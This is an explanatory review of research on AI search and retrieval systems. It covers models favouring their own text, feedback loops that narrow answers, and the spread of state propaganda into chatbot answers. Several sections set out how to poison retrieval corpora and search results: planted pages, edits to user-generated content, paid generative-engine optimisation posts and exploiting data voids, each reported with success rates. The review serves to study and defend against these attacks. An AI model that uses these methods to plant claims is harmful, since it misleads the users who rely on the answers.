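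*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025). Five language models chose between a human-written description of a product, research paper or film and a description of the same item written by one of the five models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. But the models showed no clear preference for their own text. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The order of presentation had a much larger effect, and alone typically decided about 40% of the choices in the runs that recorded it.

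An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues did find that models favoured passages they had written, by about 15 points in Żatuchin's analysis. But each passage there contained the model's own answer to the question, whereas the product descriptions all used the same facts. A model that relied on its own passage may have been repeating the answer it would have given without any passage.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that a model's preference for its own text depends on the task. When they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to rate passages for quality, both models scored their own rewrites above the human originals. When the researchers asked how well each passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 no longer had a significant preference, and it rated true human passages above false passages it had written. Contrary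 to the paper's title, Llama 2 still preferred its own text on both sets of questions, and on one of them the gap more than doubled.

Authorship labels can have the opposite effect. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that telling a model who wrote each source changed the quality of its citations by 3 to 18%, and that models can favour sources labelled as human-written.

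Druck and Smith found a much larger effect when they had a model expand its own answer to a question into an online article, then put the article among real web pages and asked the question again. The model cited its own article 39% of the time, compared with 9% for machine-written pages from the web and 7% for human-written ones. Quality explains part of the difference, because the model's articles answered the question more directly. But among pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the others. After controlling for eight quality scores, Druck and Smith estimate that a page was 26 percentage points more likely to be cited if the model had written it, and that machine authorship in general made no difference.

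They couldn't determine whether the cause was the article's style or its content. Żatuchin's analysis found little sign that models favour their own style, which makes content more likely, but it covered older models and a different task. An article that expands a model's answer almost inevitably contains what the model was about to write, so it is easy to cite. If content is the cause, a person who asks ChatGPT for the best restaurants in San Francisco and writes up the list in her own words could have the same influence, and an AI detector would not flag her page.

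### Human pages drop out of the results

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation of the whole loop, took 200 factual questions from each of four test sets and started with a corpus of human-written text. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each answered every question, and the researchers added the answers to the corpus. The models then answered again using whatever the search returned, and those answers went into the corpus too. This continued for ten rounds.

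Adding AI-written text improved retrieval at first. On one set of trivia questions, BM25's top five results included a document containing the right answer 82% of the time, up from 62.5%. In later rounds, this measure fell by about a fifth on average across the search methods. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every set of questions. Some decline in the share of human text was likely because the experiment added five new texts per question each round, which made 50 by the tenth round, enough to fill the top 50 on their own.

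Yet the models answered about as many questions correctly at the end as at the beginning, because the search results got worse mainly for questions the models were already getting wrong. By the end, almost all of the top five documents contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost none did for questions they answered wrongly. Correct human-written pages sank in the rankings for both kinds of question, but where the models were right, correct machine-written pages replaced them.

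But the mistakes had become harder to correct. After the first few rounds, the answers to fewer than 1% of questions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, between rounds. If the models had recommended salt for a weedy lawn in the first round, pages recommending salt would probably have filled the results by the tenth and pushed the gardening site that warned against it far down the list.

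### From pool share to exposure share

Yu and colleagues used newer models and a design without feedback. For each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries, they collected ten pages from Google's results. In each of 20 rounds, they added one page per query, which GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote from a random selection of the original ten. The system always retrieved ten pages. By the last round, machine-written pages made up 20 of the 30 available for each query (67%) and 81% of the pages BM25 retrieved.

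Shares like these are easier to compare as odds. A share $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a pool share of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. At that pool share, BM25's exposure share was 68.09%, or odds of about 2.1 to 1 (0.6809/0.3191), so retrieval had roughly doubled the odds.

| Round | Pool share | Pool odds | Exposure share (BM25) | Exposure odds | Exposure odds ÷ pool odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
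| 5 | 33% | 0.50 | 43% | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 | 68% | 2.13 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 2.00 | 81% | 4.25 | 2.1 |

The small pool at round 5 explains why the advantage of machine-written pages appears to grow between rounds 5 and 10 in the last column. At round 5 there were only 15 pages per query, and the system retrieved ten of them. Even if it retrieved all five machine-written pages, they would fill only half of the places, so the exposure share couldn't exceed 50% and the ratio in the last column couldn't exceed 2.

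A fairer comparison uses the odds of getting in for each kind of page. At round 5, an average of 4.3 of the five machine-written pages got in and 0.7 did not, or odds of about 6.1 to 1. For the human-written pages, 5.7 got in and 4.3 did not, or about 1.3 to 1. The odds for machine-written pages were therefore about 4.5 times as high. The ratio was also about 4.5 at round 10, so the advantage was constant between those rounds and the cap had hidden part of it. By round 20 the ratio had fallen to 2.9, perhaps because the human-written pages that still got in were the ones that best matched their queries.

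Source bias can't easily explain this advantage, because in the rewriting experiment BM25 either favoured human text or had no preference. The machine-written pages matched the queries better by design, because GPT-5-nano was told to include high-weight words from the originals and it merged material from several pages into one.

The new pages were also more accurate than those they displaced. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model compare every page with the reference answer, and it rated 67% of the machine-written pages and 52% of the originals as correct. It is therefore unsurprising that the system's accuracy held up. With BM25, the system answered 68.2% of queries correctly at the start and 67.7% at the end. With a language model as the ranker, the figure rose from 68.4% to 70.2%.

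In a second scenario, the added pages contained plausible but wrong names and numbers. BM25 ranked these pages well below the originals, giving them 24% of the places when they made up 50% of the pool and 19% when they made up 67%. The language-model ranker gave them less than 0.1%. The answers almost never cited the added pages, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

These results probably understate the danger from a competent attacker. GPT-5-nano wrote the false pages without seeing the genuine ones, so the ranker may have rejected them because they matched the queries poorly, not because they were false. About 38% of the false pages also contained the correct answer. A copy of a good page with one number changed would be a harder test.

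### Many answers become one

Most questions in *Spiral of Silence* have a single right answer, but Druck and Smith studied questions that don't, such as "What are the best video games of all time today?" In each round of their simulations, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of web pages. They then turned one or more answers into articles and made these available for the next round. They considered a question collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. For open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the test was whether every pair of answers they checked said essentially the same thing.

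Of 1,528 simulations covering 1,019 questions, 1,216 (80%) ended in collapse. About 8% were already collapsed before the model had seen any of its own articles. In a control without those articles, the answers did not collapse.

The researchers ran three versions. In the first, they replaced every reference in each round with an article the model had written. In the second, they replaced only one reference per round. In the third and most realistic version, the new articles joined a searchable pool and competed with the original pages. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the collapse rates on questions that compare named things were 88%, 88% and 77%, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers tested only with one replacement per round, also collapsed on most questions.

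Replacing one article raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. Replacing every reference at once raised it only a little further, to 29%.

In the video game example, the first ten answers agreed on a few titles and differed on the rest. By the fifth round, every game appeared either in all ten answers or in none. *Half-Life* was in all ten original answers but was gone by the tenth round. Like *Half-Life*, about 7% to 10% of the items that started out in every answer eventually disappeared. Answers were somewhat less likely to collapse when the first ones were longer and named more items.

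When Druck and Smith ran the question about the best Twitch streamers nine times, different names remained each time. The final list depended partly on which answer happened to become an article first. This is more worrying than if the answers had converged on the best-supported list.

### How closely do the simulations match the web?

None of the three simulations adds new human writing, so the machine-written share of the pool can only rise. On the real web, people keep publishing. If human and machine writers each add the same number of pages on a topic every month, the pool share approaches 50%. If retrieval also doubles the odds that a retrieved page is machine-written, as BM25 roughly did in Yu and colleagues' study, the exposure share settles at about two-thirds. It would go higher only if people wrote less, machines wrote more, or the retrieval advantage grew. The measured shares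 of machine-written citations, roughly 10% to 43% depending on the questions and the detector, are still below that level.

Two of Druck and Smith's three designs also assume that the system retrieves the self-authored article. In practice, such a page has to get into an index and outrank everything else on the subject. The other design, which uses a searchable pool, drops this assumption, and 77% of its comparison questions still collapsed. But the pool for each question began with only the few pages ChatGPT had cited for it, and every addition was an article by the same model on exactly that question. Pages on the web come from many models and were usually written to answer slightly different questions.

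About 40% of the original references, the real web pages that ChatGPT had cited for the comparison questions, were already machine-written, yet only 3% of those questions were collapsed at the start. A large amount of machine-written text evidently doesn't make answers uniform by itself. The danger in these simulations comes from pages that repeat the model's own answer, and nobody knows how common those are on the real web. Druck and Smith couldn't identify them among the original references, and they didn't test what happens when one model retrieves articles by another.

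### Less diverse is not the same as less accurate

Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers should converge when only one is right. If ten answers all name the same draft picks for a football team, the system is working. But when answers about the best restaurants in a city converge, other restaurants are left out for no good reason, which is a loss even if every restaurant listed is good.

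Less diversity among sources can also make answers less accurate. Suppose a yes-or-no question has five relevant pages, each with a 67% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a system that gives the majority answer will be right about 80% of the time. If all five pages derive from one original, it will be right only 67% of the time, even though no single page has become less accurate.

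Something like this may have happened in the simulation by Yu and colleagues. The machine-written pages were correct more often than the pages they replaced, which should have improved the answers, but accuracy stayed flat when BM25 was the retriever. The new pages were all composed from the same ten originals, so they may have repeated one another's errors and cancelled the gain. This explanation is unconfirmed because the researchers didn't measure whether the pages' errors overlapped.

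## How easily can someone plant a claim in an AI system's answers?

Planting a claim is easy when few reliable pages address the question, and much harder when many do. In laboratory tests, attackers who could write directly into a corpus got the answer they wanted almost every time. On the live web, researchers got 8 of 10 AI search platforms to cite a concept they had made up, but had little success with a question that was already widely discussed.

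### Poisoning a corpus in the laboratory

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the system fetches the planted text when someone asks the target question. The generation condition is that the text then leads the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook, then the head of Apple.

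These conditions can conflict. A page that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but gives the model no answer, while a convincing article about Cook's new job may not resemble the question enough for the retriever to choose it. Zou and colleagues wrote texts that met both conditions without seeing the corpus, the retriever or the model. For one set of questions, they added five texts per question to a corpus of 2,681,468, and the system gave the answer they had chosen 97% of the time.

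Five texts are about two millionths of that corpus. They can still be a large share of what the model reads, because a retriever passes on only the closest matches. If the model receives five texts, all five may be the attacker's. A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported that an attack with a single planted text per question worked better than earlier attacks.

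Both studies assume that the attacker can write to the corpus, so the 97% figure is for an attacker whose texts are already in it. Zou and colleagues suggest that an outsider could edit Wikipedia or post fake news, and that an insider could add files to a company's private collection. But a search engine may never index a new post on the open web, and if it does, the post competes with every other page on the subject.

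For the open web, it helps to split the chance of success into two factors:

$$P(\text{claim in answer}) = P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{claim in answer}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Most laboratory studies of newer models measure only the last factor, because they place the planted page among the search results themselves.

### Planted pages in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced either the top search result or the top three with invented pages promoting a product or service, and the models could search again before answering. The share of attacks that ended with the model recommending what the pages promoted ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.8%.

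Success rates varied widely with the kind of attack. A single page posing as an institution's succeeded 14% of the time, averaged over the models. Three pages that seemed to come from unrelated sources succeeded 25% of the time, and three that cited one another 37%. Text hidden from human readers almost never worked. Adding distinct sources helped the attacker, but repeating one source didn't.

When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that did not recommend the product still shifted noticeably in its favour.

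A low success rate for planted claims doesn't always show good judgement, because a model may also reject true claims. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked models about add-on skills for AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake, accepting invented skills in 17 of 18 cases.

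In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested a subtler change. They collected ten real search results for each of 225 products, mostly in Chinese, and replaced only the main brand name in the top three with a made-up one. Twelve models recommended the fake product between 13% and 74% of the time. When only one page was altered and it came first, the two most vulnerable models recommended the fake product 27% of the time. In any lower position, the same page worked only 1% to 4% of the time in the six models tested.

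The two studies rank the models differently. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in the test by Chen and colleagues, at 31.4%, and the least vulnerable in the test by Luo and Chen, at 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in the first test and 49.8% in the second. One possible reason is that a genuine review with one name changed looks less suspicious than a new page that pushes a product, which may read like an advertisement. The models tested by Chen and colleagues could also look for other evidence, while those tested by Luo and Chen had to answer from the ten pages. Neither study isolates the cause, so a claim that one model resists poisoning better than another means little without the details of the test.

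Letting a model search more than once seems to help. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a collection of 72,039 real web pages and added 770 pages promoting invented brands, about 1% of the total. The two models compared this way recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer after one search, even on questions where they saw a planted page under both conditions.

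But the ten agents in the main test rarely used the opportunity to check a brand. They went on to find independent evidence in only about 2% of the runs where they encountered a fake one. The planted pages came in three versions: a bare assertion, the same claim inside a natural-looking guide, and the claim supported by ratings, certificates and reports. Once agents had seen the brand, they recommended it 43% of the time on average with the bare assertion and 51% with the apparent evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 30% to 52%.

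Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a model easier to fool. Luo and Chen found that two small models were fooled more often when they reasoned before answering, by 18 and 9 percentage points. Bi and colleagues found that two larger models were fooled less often when they reasoned, by 10 and 16 points. This may be because their agents could search again when a claim looked doubtful. A model limited to polluted pages may just produce better arguments for the fake product.

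### Adding a sentence to someone else's page

An attacker can add a claim to a page that already ranks well and accepts contributions, instead of trying to get a new page to rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions through several research agents. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few forum threads and videos. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

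The team then simulated an attack on three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Whenever a real search returned the chosen page, their software added about 13 words to the short summary the agent received, promoting an invented product or business. They changed nothing on the web. This design measures both factors in the equation.

| Research agent | Search returned the page | Report named the fake, if the page was returned | Report named the fake, all runs |
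|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM's report on Mexican food near Austin described Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, as "highly recommended" after a single sentence praising it appeared in the summary of a Reddit thread. That wording makes one anonymous remark sound like a consensus.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats adding text to an existing page as a separate kind of attack from publishing a new one. It notes that the added text benefits from the ranking and credibility of its host, so a filter that blocks unfamiliar sites won't catch it.

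The results may not carry over to commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the attack on them because that would have meant putting false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. Instead, they counted citations and found that user-contributed pages made up 12.1% of those in Gemini's research reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's, so the same attack would probably reach OpenAI's agent much less often.

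### From search spam to GEO

Companies have long tried to influence the search results that bring them customers. Search engine optimisation (SEO) brings in more than $80 billion a year, according to a figure that Zhang and colleagues cite. Much of this work is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title, but spammers fill pages with popular search terms or build networks of sites that link to one another.

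The industry now also targets AI answers. A spam page in a list of links still has to attract a click, and a reader who opens it can see that it looks poorly made or that a seller wrote it. An AI answer can repeat the page's claim in the system's own words, next to claims from better sources, and many readers never open the link. Writing and placing content so that AI systems cite or repeat it is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). It can be honest, as when a manufacturer publishes accurate specifications in a form that is easy to quote, but it can also consist of fake reviews. An outsider usually can't tell from a citation alone whether someone paid for the page.

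Traditional SEO mostly meant raising the ranking of the client's own site, but a GEO vendor may instead post on public platforms that AI systems already cite. Luo and Chen found that such open platforms supplied the top search result for 52% of their product questions, and at least one of the top three for 74%.

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme to the business of planting claims in AI answers. Bi and colleagues recount that investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Many real companies sell fitness trackers, so a crowded market evidently doesn't guarantee protection. But the demonstration doesn't give a success rate, because viewers don't learn how many attempts failed.

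### Ordinary posts on the live web

The best evidence on success rates comes from Liu and colleagues, the Fudan University team that bought posts from a GEO vendor. In March 2026, they put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites.

The citations were concentrated on a few sites to very different degrees. The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu. Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, about 13.5 times those sites' share on the other platforms. The lists of top sites overlapped little, so a post that reaches one chatbot may not reach another.

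On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of the ten sites each AI platform cited most. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. At 18 of them, any review took only minutes, and 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Others were harder to post on. Reddit, for example, requires a record of well-received contributions and often deletes posts.

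In April, the team published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine publishing platforms. The topics were:

- the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method of managing fuel in space
- an invented ergonomic keyboard
- whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a real debate to which they added an invented statistic.

Each article contained made-up names and numbers that the team could search for in later answers. Over the next seven days, they collected 1,004 answers from the ten platforms. Of these, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a made-up detail. The rates for each topic below are estimates that assume the answers were split evenly among the three topics.

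| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | about 39% | about 20% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | about 1% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | about 5% | about 1% |
| All three | 9 of 10 | 17.5% | 7.5% |

Liu and colleagues also report higher figures that count each platform's answers only from its first citation onward. By that count, 62.9% of answers about the invented concept cited an article, compared with 18.8% of answers about junior programmers. These figures help in judging how a platform behaves once it has found a page, but they overstate an attacker's overall chance of success.

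The contrast between the concept and the programmers fits the idea that existing coverage protects a topic. But this compares only one topic of each kind, and the two differ in other ways. Even the keyboard and the concept, which were equally fictitious, differed because people asking about the keyboard were also asking which keyboard to buy, a subject with plenty of other pages to cite.

To check whether the result for the concept was a fluke, the team invented ten more things, including a snack shop, a toy, a television show and a theme park, and published only three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one platform's answers. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the platforms misread its name and searched for something else. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. DeepSeek cited none of the posts, as in the earlier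 test.

An answer can repeat a detail without endorsing it. One that described the snack shop would count as repeating the detail even if it included the warning "only one source mentions this." The study doesn't measure how often answers included such warnings or whether readers believed them.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In another experiment, the team wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that AI platforms often cited. The article on that site always appeared in AI answers first. On a rarely cited site, even the most successful topic needed 20 posts before any appeared in an answer. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

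Posting more did increase citations on a site that the platforms already favoured. A topic with one post there received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 posts received 128. But each post count was tested on a different invented topic, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

The $14 purchase shows how cheaply someone can buy the whole process. The vendor delivered 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. They came from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses, which may make them harder to recognise than posts from new accounts. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 13 companies that sell GEO or related services. Those serving the English-language market advertised entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month. One Chinese company claimed more than 800 clients, but the researchers didn't verify such claims or test whether the services worked.

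### Data voids

Invented topics work so well because nobody else has written about them, which makes them data voids. A retriever can still return the best matches it has. Since BM25 favours rare words, the few pages that contain an invented name score far above all others when a query includes that name. The model then receives pages that agree with one another because they all come from the same person.

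Two people showed early in 2026 how quickly someone can fill a gap in the available information. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes publishing an AI-generated article on her blog about a Google ranking update that never happened. According to the article, Google's staff had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within a day, AI Overviews was presenting the update as fact. When asked about the pizza, it connected the detail to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but with a caveat that it didn't match Google's official announcements.

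Ray wondered whether her site's good reputation had helped. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the same thing on a personal site that gets little traffic, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article ranking technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs, supposedly after a contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google began presenting him as the champion. Claude did not repeat the claim, according to a passage Ray quotes from his article.

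Competition probably explains why these attempts succeeded while the 40 posts on WordPress failed. The title of Germain's article nearly matched the question, and nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no measurable interest in the subject. Liu and colleagues chose obscure but real destinations, so other pages about them existed. Search engines also may not have indexed the WordPress site within the week.

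Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to lower-quality results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. That is a fair point about the hot dog claim, because hardly anyone would ask about it. Ray objects that it doesn't excuse a product that had been running for two years and reaches an enormous number of people.

Her objection is stronger for voids that people do run into. Some exist because reliable sources haven't caught up. In March 2026, Ray found AI-generated articles listing the "winners and losers" of a real Google update that was still rolling out. Others come from careless publishing. In 2025, Perplexity told her about a September "Perspective" update that never happened, citing the blogs of two marketing agencies. Ray suspects that the claim originated in one AI-generated article and that other automated sites copied it, though she hasn't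 traced the original.

A scammer can also prompt people to ask about a subject that few other pages cover. Someone who sees an advertisement for an unfamiliar investment fund may ask a chatbot whether it is genuine, and the only pages about the fund may be the scammer's. It then matters little that nobody was searching for the fund's name a week earlier.

AI systems differ in how well they handle unfamiliar names. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs asked 56 questions about Xarumei, an invented brand, including leading questions about events that had never happened. Two versions of ChatGPT handled 53 or 54 of them correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a test by another marketing firm, Fractl, in which AI models recommended a fictional company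 in up to 100% of runs, a figure that gives only the worst case.

### Risky shops

Data voids can also affect shopping questions about real brands. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped trading independently, scammers built convincing copies of its online shop, and ChatGPT recommended some of them, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. People still searched for the brand, but its own website no longer competed with the copies.

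A larger test suggests that this wasn't an isolated case. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked three chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand's products or which regional websites it has. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs.

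Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it. If the three chatbots gave equal numbers of answers, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. The problem was worst for smaller brands, and questions about regional websites were particularly likely to produce a bad link. Both results are consistent with chatbots doing worse when they have fewer reliable pages to draw on. Thousands of pages point to a famous brand's real shop, but when a small brand has no regional website, anyone can publish a page that claims to be it.

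The test doesn't show that anyone built these sites to influence chatbots. Scammers ran fake shops long before AI search, and a chatbot could find one through ordinary search results. Landymore gives no comparable figure for a standard search engine, so it isn't clear whether shoppers would have been safer using one.

### Which questions are easy to influence?

Laboratory and field results seem to conflict because the attacker controlled different things in different studies. The table covers the main studies and leaves out results for systems with special defences.

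| Study | Where the planted text went | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Directly into the corpus | The chosen wrong answer | 97% |
| Luo and Chen | The top three search results | Fake product in the answer | 13–74% |
| Chen and colleagues | The top one or three search results | Planted product recommended | 0–31% |
| Bi and colleagues | A fixed collection, counting only runs where the agent saw it | Fake brand recommended | 27–69% |
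| Zhang and colleagues | The search summary of a popular page | Fake name in the report | 22–37% |
| Liu and colleagues, three topics | Public posts on the live web | Invented detail in the answer | 7.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, ten invented topics | Public posts on the live web | Invented detail in the answer | 28.8% |

Attacks succeeded most often when the attacker could write to the corpus, and least often in one of the tests on the live web. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models, questions and definitions of success differ. The last two rows describe the most similar tests, but their success rates differ almost fourfold. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of topics, since the ten-topic test left out established debates.

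The laboratory and the web differ most on questions with one well-documented answer. In the test by Zou and colleagues, five planted texts per question nearly always made the system give the wrong answer the researchers had chosen. On the real web, pages that named the wrong head of OpenAI would have to outrank a great many correct ones. None of the field tests tried to change such a well-documented answer.

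Recommendations are easier to influence because no single answer is correct, but how easily depends on the product. When Luo and Chen altered the top three results, the models they tested recommended a fake restaurant or other dining option 82% of the time, a fake supplement 60% of the time and a fake phone or computer 23% of the time. They attribute the difference to what the models learned in training. A model has learned the names of the main phone makers, so an unfamiliar one stands out, but it can't have learned the name of every restaurant in a city.

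Even when a model is easily misled by a planted page on some topic, searches on that topic may rarely return the page. Zhang and colleagues found almost no forum pages that came up repeatedly for questions about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the results. The page they chose to alter never came up in their test. The attack was more successful when they later tried 460 questions, adapted from online supplement forums, about compounds with little authoritative evidence behind them. Searches returned an altered page for 21.5% of these questions, and 10% of all the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

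Plausibility also matters. Once an altered page came up, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies, but they didn't test this.

The live-web experiments leave out the subjects where a false answer could do the most harm. Liu and colleagues avoided medicine, finance and politics so as not to mislead real users. Some evidence on politics comes from propaganda that governments have already put online.

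## Does state propaganda get into chatbots' answers?

Chatbots sometimes repeat or cite state propaganda, but published rates range from under 10% to about 70% of answers. The rates differ mostly because researchers asked different questions and used different criteria for counting an answer. Nearly all of the audits concern Russia, and several test the suspicion that a network of websites called Pravda exists to influence language models.

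### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a group of automated news sites that publish nothing original. Software copies items from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages, organisations or politicians, including Estonia, NATO and Emmanuel Macron. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network was still active in early February 2026, when more than twenty of its sites ran an unsupported story about a call between Volodymyr Zelensky and Belgium's prime minister, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

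The best-known figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year, from American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The American nonprofit counted 2,134 articles published by 10 of the network's 97 sites in 48 hours and scaled up. The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of them, and without it the same method gives about 2 million a year. But the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites combined, so the true figure is probably above 3.6 million. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* puts the total number of articles since 2014 at more than 5.8 million.

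Few people read these articles. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Pravda channel on Telegram had eight followers.

### Is the network meant for machines?

The American Sunlight Project inferred that such a large and little-read network was probably aimed at software, including the crawlers that collect text for search engines and for training language models. It named the tactic LLM grooming. The sites seem to make no effort to keep human readers. They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and some pages misspell the BRICS group of countries as "BRIKS" because they were automatically translated from Russian. The nonprofit also cited the timing, dating the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release.

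All of this evidence is circumstantial, since a cheap automated operation that had failed to find an audience would look much the same. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) dates the launch to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which also weakens the case that the network was built to influence chatbots. Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimisation, but spammers were doing that long before chatbots. The American Sunlight Project itself offered two other possible motives, both compatible with influencing chatbots. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people come across their claims, or to make each claim seem to come from several places, because people are more likely to believe what they have heard repeatedly.

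The most explicit statement of intent came in January 2025, when John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites have carried some of his stories, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs them. His remark shows that someone was promoting the idea to officials, but not that the idea works. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

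There is similar evidence about the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded in 2021. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. Miller (2026), who leads research on the group for the British think tank Demos, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 98% of the pages his team audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. He takes this as a sign that the group's sites are built for machines. But any organisation that wants search engines to find it has a reason to let crawlers in, so the figure would be more informative if it were compared with one for genuine human rights groups.

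Some of this material has reached the text that developers use for training. In April 2026, DFRLab reported finding Pravda pages in Common Crawl, along with signs that language models had absorbed them. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state appear in training datasets, and that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The second finding is only a correlation, but a government that controls its press could influence models through their training data without intending to.

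### How often do chatbots repeat the claims?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda in 33.6% of 450 answers. They refuted the claims in 48.2% of answers and did neither in 18.2%. NewsGuard tested 15 claims on each chatbot, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. It asked about the claim neutrally, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

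The 33% is the share of answers that repeated a claim, whatever the source, though many people misread it as a measure of Pravda's influence. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to the network, and some of those refuted the claim. Since 151 answers repeated a claim, at least 95 did so without linking to Pravda. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources, and others may have drawn on the outlets that Pravda copies.

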